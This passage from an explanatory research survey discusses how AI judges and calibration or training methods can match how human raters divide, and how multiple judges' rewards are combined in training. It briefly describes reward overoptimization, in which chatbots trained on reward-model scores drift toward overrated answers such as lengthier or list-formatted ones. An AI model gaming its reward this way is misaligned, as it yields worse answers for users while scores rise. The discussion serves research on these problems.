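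The choice of model seems to affect agreement between labels more than the choice of persona does. He and colleagues found this in a preliminary test for their study of tutoring transcripts, in which they told models to imitate different experts.

Even if a model played every role perfectly, persona prompts would be limited by how well a person's background predicts their judgments. In the PluriHarms study, raters' values, politics and other traits explained very little of the variance in their harm ratings. Two people who fit the same description often disagree, for reasons the persona prompt doesn't include.

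### Imitating raters from examples

A rater's earlier labels are usually more informative than a description of the rater. Simulated Annotators, a method introduced in *Trust or Escalate* (2025), puts a few of them in the prompt. The judge sees five comparisons labelled by one person, then compares two new answers. The researchers repeat this with examples from five people and average the resulting probabilities:

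confidence = max over y of (1/N) Σ_j p(y | item, examples from rater j)

Suppose the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.62, so the combined confidence is low even though each prompt produced a fairly confident judgment.

With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, this lowered the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 on chatbot answers and from 0.196 to 0.039 on summaries. But the error was measured against the raters' majority choice. The oracle experiment on ChaosNLI showed that a low error of that kind is not evidence that confidence matches the share of people who agree.

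A control experiment also suggests that the method may not depend much on imitating people. When the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with coin flips, the error was 0.113 on chatbot answers and 0.079 on summaries, so random labels produced about 85% and 75% of the improvement. Most of the benefit probably comes from averaging over varied prompts, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

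The most direct evidence about disagreement comes from three to five extra human votes on each pair of chatbot answers. On average, 90.2% of raters chose the majority answer where the system was confident enough to give a verdict, compared with 81.5% where it declined to judge. The difference is real but is only about half a standard deviation. This result also comes from a version of the method that didn't imitate individuals, because the dataset had only one original label per pair.

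The method is more convincing as a way to decide when to trust a judge. A developer can use 500 human-labelled comparisons to set a confidence threshold that guarantees, with 90% probability, a chosen rate of agreement with human verdicts. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs. The guarantee relies on the human labels, so it holds even if the judge's confidence doesn't match how divided people are.

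### Fitting a map from judge to raters

A calibrator learns from items that both the judge and people have labelled. The simplest kind works like a lookup table. If people gave the answers that the judge scored 5 a 5 in 60% of cases, a 4 in 30% and a 3 in 10%, the calibrator assigns those proportions to every later answer the judge scores 5. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) fits a linear map for this purpose. Its example is translations graded from 0 to 6, where AI judges mostly used the top of the scale and people did not.

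Some calibration methods correct a judge's scores without estimating how people divide on each item. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) applies one such method, quantile matching, to AI judges. It matches the judge's scores to human scores by rank, so if the judge's median score is 8 and the human median is 6, an 8 becomes a 6. The corrected scores are then distributed across the dataset much as human scores are, but each answer still has a single score.

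Calibrators can work with few human labels, but they need some minimum number. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recalibrates a judge from a small set of human labels and calculates confidence intervals for the estimated differences between the judge and people. Mukherjee and colleagues found that with fewer than about 40 human-rated items, they could not tell whether rescaling a judge's scores helped or hurt. Putting the same items in the judge's prompt as examples worked better.

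Inoshita and colleagues tested three calibrators on their 28 emotions. Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens every prediction. Bias correction subtracts the judge's average excess for each emotion, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If a judge overuses "disapproval" by 18 points, for example, bias correction takes 18 points off the "disapproval" share in each prediction before rescaling. Isotonic regression fits a curve for each emotion that never slopes downwards and converts the judge's share into the corresponding human share.

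| Divergence from raters | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it for Qwen3-8B, which had little systematic bias to correct. Every model's divergence remained far above the 0.299 of the small classifier trained on the same kind of data. Inoshita and colleagues write that isotonic regression also improved the correlation between the judge's entropy and the raters', but their results table gives only the divergences.

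More flexible calibrators let every label's probability affect every other label. Dirichlet calibration takes the judge's probabilities q and computes

softmax(W ln q + b)

where softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. The fitted matrix W determines how much each of the judge's probabilities counts, and the constants b make some labels more common than others on every item.

NAPHA (Steindl and colleagues, 2026) sorts items into three equal groups by the entropy of the judge's proportions. It corrects each group with its own small neural network, because a decided judge may need a different correction from an undecided one. It was designed for stated proportions, so it works with commercial models whose internal probabilities are hidden.

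### Training the judge on proportions

A calibrator uses only the judge's output, so if a judge gives two comments the same probabilities, the calibrator must give them the same corrected proportions, even if people disagree about only one of them. Training can change how the judge responds to the text itself.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, a paper published at the NeurIPS conference as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), fine-tune a judge with the loss

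w × KL(p‖q) + (1 − w) × CE(r, q)

Here p is the raters' proportions, q is the judge's, and r is the majority label. The first term rewards matching the proportions. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy for a single correct answer, which the researchers add to make training more stable.

The second term pulls predictions away from the raters' actual split and towards the majority. The loss is lowest when q equals wp + (1 − w)r. If raters split 60/40 and w is 0.8, the prediction with the lowest loss is 68/32.

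With few raters, p is unreliable, so Chen and colleagues train the judge against the worst case. Before each update, they search for the proportions within a fixed distance of p that maximise the judge's KL divergence, and use those as the target. Suppose three of five raters choose a label, the judge predicts 0.8 for it, and the allowed distance is 0.1. The search moves the target from 0.60 to about 0.53, which raises the KL divergence from 0.10 to 0.18. A judge that predicted 0.6 would have a worst-case divergence of only 0.01. The procedure therefore penalises confident predictions that the labels only weakly support.

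The allowed distance is the same for every item, but sampling error shrinks as the number of raters grows. A share based on 100 raters therefore needs a much smaller distance than one based on three.

Chen and colleagues report closer matches to human judgments than untrained commercial models or judges trained only on majority labels achieved. They tested on sentence pairs, summaries and MT-Bench answers, using KL divergence and accuracy. Neither measure shows whether the judge's spread was largest on the items that divided people. Some of the human proportions are also doubtful. MT-Bench guarantees only one rater per comparison, and a single vote can't show disagreement. The summaries have ratings from experts and crowd workers, but *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports that the five crowd ratings are identical copies in about half of the records.

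### Adjusting the judge's internal state

Lyu and colleagues leave the judge's own parameters unchanged and alter its internal activity while it reads an item. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, h, to the next. Human-Residual Steering changes this list at one layer:

h′ = h + s × V × a

V contains a few directions, usually eight, in which the method can push the activity. The weights a depend on the item, and s sets the overall strength of the push. The remaining layers then process h′ as usual and produce a new probability for each rating. Training uses individual human labels to adjust V and the rule that chooses a. It fits at most 115,000 numbers, compared with 10.1 million in Lyu and colleagues' re-creation of the fine-tuning method above.

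For ratings on a scale, they train with the ranked probability score. It compares the predicted and actual chances that a rating falls at or below each point, so predicting a 4 when the rater gave a 5 is penalized less than predicting a 1.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 14 benchmarks drawn from eight datasets, including ratings of summaries and chatbot answers, ChaosNLI, and moral judgments about anecdotes. The table gives average Jensen–Shannon distances with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. They use natural logarithms, so the maximum distance is 0.83 and the figures can't be compared directly with those for emotions.

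| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature fitted to raters' proportions | 0.476 |
| NAPHA | 0.449 |
| NAPHA, given log-probabilities | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on proportions | 0.338 |

Among methods that leave the judge's parameters unchanged, steering had the smallest distance on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. For three other judges, it also did better on average than the best calibrator. The comparison may be unfair to NAPHA, because Lyu and colleagues gave it token probabilities instead of stated proportions and had no original code to work from.

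Most of the benchmarks have about three raters per item, so even a perfect prediction of a 60/40 split would differ from those raters' proportions by about 0.20 on average.

Lyu and colleagues also calculated the best correction for each test item from that item's own human ratings, which lowered the average distance to 0.179. This shows that a change at one layer can produce almost any set of proportions. It doesn't show that the judge already contained information about human disagreement, because there were at most six possible ratings and the correction was calculated from the same human ratings it was meant to match.

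### What a lower average distance proves

A calibrator can reduce the average distance without using any information about individual items. In Dirichlet calibration, if W is zero, the judge's probabilities have no effect, and b alone can give every item the typical human proportions. That would be a large improvement if the judge is badly overconfident or rarely uses the most common rating. But the judge's spread would be the same on every item, so it could not show which items are contested.

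Steering reduced the average distance on the 14 benchmarks by 0.213, and 0.188 of that came from Dirichlet calibration, a simple calibrator of this kind. Lyu and colleagues don't include a baseline that gives every item the average human proportions, so it is unclear how much of the 0.188 depends on information about individual items.

The description of the data allows a rough check on two benchmarks, the factual consistency and fluency of summaries. About 85% of the expert ratings for these are 5 out of 5, and each summary has three ratings. A judge that gave every summary a 5 with complete certainty would have an average distance between about 0.12 and 0.16, depending on how the lower ratings are spread among the summaries. Steering scored 0.159 on consistency and 0.241 on fluency. So this judge, which ignores the summaries and predicts no disagreement, would do about as well as steering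 on consistency and better on fluency.

These two benchmarks are unusually lopsided, and other results show that steering captures some differences between individual items. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, steering raised the average rank correlation between the judge's expected rating and the mean human rating from 0.449 to 0.579. Giving every item the same proportions would produce no correlation. But the correlation only measures how well the judge ranks items by their mean human rating, so a judge could predict every mean correctly and still put the same spread around each one.

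Inoshita and colleagues found that a model's ratings can have a lower average error than another model's and still be less informative. They asked four models to rate 2,000 sentences from 1 to 5 on pleasantness and two other qualities. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error (0.41, against 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini), but its pleasantness ratings correlated less with people's (0.49, against 0.67). It avoided large errors by rarely giving high or low ratings. The standard deviation of its ratings across sentences was 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for people.

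Corrections towards the typical spread can also damage good predictions. Lyu and colleagues found that the trained methods worsened 71% to 84% of predictions on the quarter of HelpSteer2 answers where the uncorrected judge had been most accurate. Some of this was inevitable, because the judge had done so well on those answers partly by luck. But a developer who needs to know which answers people agree on would still lose accuracy on many of them.

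Ruling out a uniform correction would require the correlation between the judge's spread and the raters' spread across items, which Lyu and colleagues do not report. The best evidence that training can produce such a correlation comes from the small classifiers described earlier, whose spread tracked human disagreement about hate speech and emotions better than the language models' spread did. Training on raters' proportions can therefore teach a model which texts divide people, at least when the new texts resemble the training texts.

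Better averages are useful even without that ability. Lyu and colleagues estimated the overall share of favourable ratings in two datasets by combining human ratings for a tenth of the items with the judge's predictions for all of them, much as Nakamura and colleagues did for United Nations speeches. Steering made the estimates as precise as collecting 38% to 39% more human-rated items would have. Dirichlet calibration was equivalent to collecting 21% to 26% more. The uncorrected judge barely improved precision on one dataset and reduced it on the other. These figures don't count the labels used to train the methods.

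### New tasks and new raters

Corrections would be far more valuable if a developer could fit them once and reuse them elsewhere. Lyu and colleagues trained each method on one of seven benchmarks with five-point scales and applied it to the other six. The scores here are ranked probability scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
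| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 |
| Fine-tuning on proportions | 0.450 | 0.786 |

All three methods still beat the uncorrected judge, which scored 1.096, but they lost much of their benefit. Their order also changed, with the simplest method now ahead. Steering transferred almost perfectly in one case, scoring 0.201 on the consistency of summaries when trained on their fluency, against 0.199 when trained on consistency itself. However, about 85% of ratings are 5 on both, so the method could have succeeded by carrying over how often people give each rating.

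Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, found a similar pattern with yes-or-no labels. They trained Qwen3 8B to give a label, an explanation of what might divide people, and a confidence score. A second training stage rewarded the model more the closer its implied proportions came to the raters'. On sarcasm, training lowered the average distribution distance from 0.42 to 0.15. The results were much weaker when they trained the model on one task and tested it on another.

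| Training task → test task | Distance before | Distance after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness → sarcasm | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Sentiment → sarcasm | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Sentiment → offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sarcasm → offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The distance fell every time, but the correlation barely changed or got worse. This would be expected if the model had mainly learned to give less extreme answers. On the sarcasm data, an average of 76% of raters chose the majority label, so always answering 50/50 would give a distance of about 0.24 to 0.26 on similar items, no worse than the best transferred result in the table.

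The correlation also tests only indirectly whether a model can identify contested texts. It compares the share of people who would say yes with the model's estimate of that share, so a model can score well by getting the majority label right. A model that always put 80% on the correct majority label would have a high correlation, even though its spread would be the same for every text.

A judge whose spread matches one group of raters may not match another. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge should learn the full distribution of preferences in a specified target population. "People" is too vague a target when, for example, immigrants and non-immigrants differ over what counts as hate speech.

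Among these studies, the ChaosNLI experiment comes closest to a test with new raters. Lyu and colleagues trained on sentence pairs with five labels each and tested on different pairs that 100 new people had labelled. Steering lowered the distance from 0.371 to 0.198, and Dirichlet calibration lowered it to 0.214. Both methods therefore still helped with new raters, but the two groups did the same reading task, and there is little reason to expect them to hold different values. A harder test would fit a judge to the three raters with a Western background in the Brexit dataset, then compare its predictions with the labels of the three who were Muslims or immigrants.

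## Training a model on two judges' scores: what to do when they disagree

A developer can also leave a judge's spread uncorrected and use it to set how much a model learns from each answer. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested two rules of this kind. One gives more weight to the more confident judge, and the other ignores answers that the judges rate very differently. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. The judges rated answers against each question's rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

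Training used a method called GRPO. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes, GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

signal = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive signal makes the model more likely to give that answer in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. An answer whose score equals the group mean has no effect. Only score differences within the group matter, so a judge that scores every answer one point higher produces the same signals.

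### Weighting judges by confidence

From a judge's probability p(k) for each rating k from 1 to 5, Liu and colleagues calculate its expected rating and its variance:

E = Σ k p(k)

Var = Σ (k − E)² p(k)

Each judge gets a weight of

c = 1 / (1 + Var)

and the reward is the weighted average of the expected ratings, divided by 5 to put it on a scale that ends at 1:

r = (1/5) × Σ c_j E_j / Σ c_j

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 5 and 10% to a 4. Its expected rating is 4.9, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. Another judge gives 50% to a 1 and 50% to a 5, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The plain average of the two expected ratings is 3.95, but the weighted average is 4.56.

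This weighting makes sense if the second judge is unsure because it lacks knowledge. But if half the public would give the answer a 1 and the other half a 5, the second judge's probabilities match public opinion exactly. The rule still gives it about a fifth of the weight of a judge whose probabilities reflect only half the public.

### Dropping answers that divide the judges

The other rule measures disagreement as

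d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of points on the scale. If d is above a threshold, the rule replaces the answer's reward with the mean reward of the answers it keeps. That puts the answer exactly at the group mean, so its signal is zero.

In this example, two judges rate four answers from 1 to 5, the reward is the plain average of their ratings, and the threshold is 0.3.

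| Ratings | Average | d | Signal without dropping | Reward with dropping | Signal with dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 4.5 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 4.5 | 1.07 |
| 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.65 | 4.0 | 0.53 |
| 5, 1 | 3.0 | 1.00 | −0.39 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.43 | 2.0 | −1.60 |

The rule drops only the third answer and sets its reward to 3.5, the mean of the other rewards (4.5, 4 and 2). Otherwise, training would have made that answer slightly less likely. The training signals for the other answers also change a little, because the group's mean and standard deviation are different.

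### Results on medical questions

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on 3,931 questions from HealthBench, which scores medical answers against written criteria. GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the training judges, graded the answers. To check whether this overlap biased the grades, they had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade some of the answers.

| Judges used in training | Rule | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
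|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Single judge | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Single judge | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Single judge | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Plain average, dropping | 0.295 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 | – |
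| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Both rules | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The model trained on the plain average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores did worse than the one trained on DeepSeek's scores alone. Dropping cases where the judges disagreed raised its score from 0.307 to 0.347, slightly above the best single-judge model, but the intervals overlap (0.337 to 0.357, against 0.329 to 0.349). Under the independent grader, the model trained with dropping fell behind the one trained on DeepSeek alone. The model trained with both rules stayed ahead under either grader.

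The rules are hard to compare because they weren't all tested with the same pair of judges. Google's service doesn't provide the probabilities that confidence weighting needs, so the researchers replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini. With the new pair, a plain average with dropping scored 0.295, well below either judge alone, whereas dropping had beaten the best single judge with the original pair.

In Liu and colleagues' results for the second pair, adding confidence weighting to dropping raised the score by 0.069, while adding dropping to confidence weighting raised it by 0.034. They nevertheless describe dropping as the more important rule. Some of the 0.069 gain may come from finer ratings rather than from the weights, because adding confidence weighting also replaced whole-number ratings with ones such as 4.9.

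The cleanest test of dropping answers used GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the only reward and DeepSeek's ratings only to decide which answers to drop. The model trained this way scored 0.342, compared with 0.339 without dropping, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Variation between training runs

The best model's interval, 0.353 to 0.374, lies entirely above those of the single judges. But it comes from resampling the test questions, so it doesn't account for random variation between training runs. A second run with the same settings might produce a noticeably better or worse model.

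The researchers' search for the best threshold suggests that this luck matters a lot. Because Gemini and DeepSeek gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, d was always a multiple of 1/9. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 both lie between 2/9 and 3/9, so they drop exactly the same answers. Yet the models trained with them scored 0.301 and 0.330 on a subset of 1,000 questions. Unless the software measured disagreement differently from the published formula, that gap of 0.029 is due to luck. The two rules together beat the best single judge by a smaller margin, 0.025.

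Another comparison also suggests unstable training. When Liu and colleagues weighted each judge by the probability of its most likely rating instead of by its variance, the score on the subset fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. Both runs dropped answers on which the judges' expected ratings differed by more than 1.2 points. Changing the weights could therefore move the reward for any kept answer by less than 1.2 points, so such a large fall is surprising.

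### Results on science questions

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, needs no AI grader because each question has a known answer. The researchers trained five models per method and tested them on half the questions. Models trained with the two rules together averaged 0.412, and those trained on the best single judge's scores averaged 0.406. The difference was not statistically significant.

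They also tested one model per method on all the questions, with the answer options in ten different orders. The model trained with both rules got 39.3% right (95% interval 37.6% to 41.1%). The best single-judge models got 38.4%, and the interval for the one trained on GPT-4o-mini was 37.3% to 39.5%. The science results therefore don't show that either rule beats a well-chosen single judge.

HealthBench checks whether the trained model's answers meet written criteria, and GPQA Diamond checks whether they are correct. A rule could raise these scores by removing bad ratings, even if people were no more divided about the dropped answers than about the others.

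### Why these judges disagreed

Liu and colleagues looked at some of the dropped answers from additional training runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. One question asked whether a doctor may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. People could well disagree about this, but the rubric required the answer to say the refusal should stand. The model answered that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.99 and DeepSeek's was 1.96.

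DeepSeek applied the rubric here, while GPT-4o-mini largely ignored a clear violation, so the judges were not taking opposite sides of the ethical question. Confidence weighting would have made matters worse by giving GPT-4o-mini's rating nearly full weight, because an expected rating of 4.99 out of 5 leaves almost no variance. Dropping the answer removed the undeserved high rating but also DeepSeek's correct low one, so training did nothing to discourage it.

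In these runs, the rule dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than the other judge had. This looks much more like one lenient judge and one strict one than like two groups of people with different tastes, each of which would probably have given the higher rating some of the time.

A constant difference in strictness shouldn't matter in GRPO, because it cancels out when the method compares answers within a group. But the dropping rule counts it as disagreement. If two judges rate three answers (5, 3), (4, 2) and (3, 1), they agree on the order of the answers and the distances between them. Yet d is 0.5 each time, so a threshold of 0.3 would drop all three. Putting the judges' scores on a common scale first would avoid this.

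The rule dropped 24% of answers in science but only 5% in medicine. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges disagree more about what makes a good scientific answer. But the judges were DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini for science, and Gemini and DeepSeek for medicine, so differences in strictness may also explain the gap.

### Subtracting the spread from the reward

An older approach lowers the reward when scores differ. If m is the mean score and s is the standard deviation across judges, the reward becomes

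r = m − λs

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Some versions subtract the variance instead. With two judges and λ = 1, the result is simply the lower of the two scores. The four answers in the earlier example would get rewards of 4, 4, 1 and 2, so the third answer, rated 5 and 1, would rank below the one that both judges rated 2. Dropping gives the model no reason to avoid an answer that divides the judges, whereas the penalty actively trains it to do so.

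Researchers developed these penalties because a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Past a certain point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Several reward models are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so a high average score with a large spread may mean that one of them has overrated the answer.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine scores from five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points: the plain average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They used each rule to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and judged the results with a larger reward model in place of humans. When the training labels contained errors, the plain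 average eventually led to worse answers, but the other two rules did not. For models trained by reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model removed it.

The researchers simulated human disagreement by mislabelling 25% of the comparisons, which treats every dissenting vote as a mistake about a single correct answer. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty helps against noisy labels, but it didn't include raters who want different things.

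Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and found little difference between the rules for combining scores. The plain average was usually the best or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average, or taking the lowest score, did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on one summarising task. The choice of reward models mattered more. Summaries picked by five reward models with separate pretraining beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a typical single model.

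Running several reward models also takes extra memory and computing power. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model.

### No clear winner on mathematics problems

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared the plain average with five other rules, including the standard-deviation penalty. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. Each rule then picked one answer per problem.

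| Rule | Correct answers picked |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.0% |
| Average minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 10.8% |
| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Weights based on how the models' errors vary together | 10.8% |
| Correction for influences the models share | 9.2% |
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |

The penalty's advantage over the plain average amounts to one extra correct answer in 120 problems. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points, so the test can't rule out a useful benefit. The problems were also hard for the language model, which solved only about 3% of them per attempt.

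These results don't directly contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because Afrin and Shihab selected finished answers instead of training a model on the rewards, and they did not test dropping. They also put the reward models' scores on a common scale first, which removes much of the difference in strictness that affected GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. Neither study gives strong evidence for a particular way of using the spread.

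Afrin and Shihab also explain why disagreement can be a poor guide to error. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, one shared by all the judges and one of its own. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(shared) + Var(own) / J

expected disagreement = Var(own) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for an answer. If two judges have no shared error and an own-error variance of 1, both results are 0.5. If the shared variance is 1 and the own variance is 0.2, the average's error has a variance of 1.1 but the expected disagreement is only 0.1. The judges agree more in the second case, and their average is worse. Models' errors do overlap heavily, as the panel studies found, so this case is realistic.

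Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the average score of five reward models, and about half its answers were then in list form, compared with about 8% of the human-rated answers. Summaries from a model trained in the same way doubled in length. All the reward models gave higher scores for these changes, so a penalty for disagreement would have done little to prevent them.

Liu and colleagues also saw answers grow longer. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the only judge, 97% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before. If two judges both favour long answers, dropping the cases where they disagree or penalising disagreement won't correct that bias.

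Disagreement might instead be a reason to train on an item. In a small experiment, Afrin and Shihab trained models on the prompts where the judges disagreed most. Over three training runs, a separate judge scored these models 0.023 higher on average than models trained on random prompts. The 95% interval, from −0.023 to 0.069, is too wide to show whether the choice of prompts helped.

### Moving less where scores are uncertain

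Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward unchanged and make it more costly to increase the probability of answers with uncertain scores. For each answer, training maximises

r − σ² × ln(new probability / starting probability)

where σ² is the variance of the answer's score. Doubling an answer's probability costs 0.69 if the variance is 1 and 2.77 if it is 4. The ordinary method they compare this with charges the same for every answer.

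They trained 80 models with each method for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. The average true reward was statistically the same, but the new method's results varied less from run to run, with a variance 2.5 to 9 times smaller. The new method also made models less likely to end up worse than the starting model. For GPT-2, a small, old model, that chance fell from 29% to 5%. The drop was smaller in other combinations, such as from 29% to 24%.

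GPT-2's rewards came from ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings, but the models gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman. People would have little to disagree about in that answer, so much of the spread must have come from chance in training the reward models.

For the other combinations, Banerjee and colleagues tried to measure human disagreement directly. They told a judge that it represented a diverse population and asked it for a range of scores on a 1-to-100 scale, wider where people would disagree strongly. They trained on random scores from within each range and defined the true reward as the range's midpoint. They didn't compare the ranges with any human ratings.

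The midpoint is a questionable definition of the true reward. If half the population would give a poem 20 and the other half 80, the method treats 50 as correct and both groups' scores as noise. Using the midpoint is reasonable when scores differ through random error, but here it gives the poem a score that nobody would choose.

### If the dropped answers are the ones that divide people

None of these experiments collected several people's ratings of the dropped or penalised answers, so it is unclear how often those answers divide people. The lenient judge in Liu and colleagues' study suggests that many don't. But there is some reason to expect an overlap between judges' and people's disagreements, because *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found one when judges scored travel plans for groups.

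A judge's score for such a plan depends on how much weight it implicitly gives each traveller's satisfaction, and those weights can shift between evaluations. If two travellers would both rate a plan 7 out of 10, its score is 7 whatever the weights. If one would rate it 10 and the other 4, the score is 7 with equal weights, but 7.6 or 6.4 with a 60/40 split, depending on who gets more weight. The score is therefore less stable for the plan that divides the travellers.

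Zheng and colleagues measured how much scores varied when plans were reworded without changing their content. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. However, shifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in a test that isolated them. Most of the instability had other causes, so a rule that drops unstable scores would remove the scores of some plans that divide people and of many that don't.

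If a rule drops the answers that divide people, the model keeps its existing tendency to give or avoid them. Suppose a user asks for help that some people think a chatbot should give and others think it should refuse. One judge rates helpful answers 5 and refusals 1, the other does the reverse, and both rate a vague answer 3. The rule drops the helpful answers and the refusals. The vague answer that remains scores exactly the group mean, so the group has no effect on training, and the model goes on helping or refusing as it usually did before.

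A penalty with λ = 1 gives the helpful answers and the refusals a reward of 1 and the vague answer a reward of 3. The model learns to be vague, even if almost everyone would prefer one of the other two. A plain average gives all three a reward of 3, so the model doesn't change. In this case, dropping has the same result.

The results differ when one side is larger. Suppose 80% of people would rate an answer 5 and 20% would rate it 1, and a panel of ten judges splits the same way. Training on the average, 4.2, would favour this answer over one that everybody rates 3. Dropping answers that judges disagree on would remove this one, because its highest and lowest ratings are four points apart, and the model would learn nothing from the majority's preference. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers the answer's reward to 2.6, below the answer rated 3.

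Liu and colleagues warn that the dropping rule may also remove answers in which only one judge noticed a real safety problem. They tried reusing the dropped answers later in training, but this brought no improvement.

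## Combining rewards when people's values conflict

Suppose a developer collects judgments of two answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Answer A gets a 9 in 60% of judgments and a 3 in the other 40%. Answer B always gets a 6. A averages 6.6, with a standard deviation of 2.9, and B averages 6. Whether training should favour A or B depends on what caused the spread in A's scores.

If A has one true quality and the judgments scatter around it at random, the spread only makes the average less certain. With ten judgments, the standard error is 2.9/√10, or 0.93. Subtracting half the standard error as a precaution leaves A at 6.1, still ahead of B. More judgments would shrink it.

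If A's scores come from two groups of people, the standard deviation stays at 2.9 however many judgments the developer collects. Subtracting half of it lowers A's score to 5.1, so B ranks higher. A rule that protects the worst-off group also picks B, because that group gets 3 from A and 6 from B. The plain average still picks A. If the judge can't predict how people divide, it makes sense to collect human labels before applying any of these rules.

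### Borda counts in ordinary preference learning

Most chatbot developers collect comparisons instead of scores and fit one reward to all of them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that reward represents when the model's input omits something that affects people's choices. This missing information, which they call hidden context, may be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or even the day of the week.

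When people with conflicting values compare answers, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their combined comparisons provably ranks the answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the others. Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins, apart from a small correction that stops the scores from growing without limit. An answer that wins more often therefore gets a higher score, regardless of how strongly each person cared.

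If we add an answer C that everyone rates 4, and people always pick the answer they rate higher, A beats both B and C in 60% of comparisons, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, so its average win rate is 70%. The learned reward therefore puts B above A, although most people prefer A, A has the higher average rating, and A would have won without C. A's supporters could also restore its lead by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average win rate to 40%.

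In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to check how often the choice of comparisons matters. They estimated how strongly each political group favoured each option. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top choice on 136.

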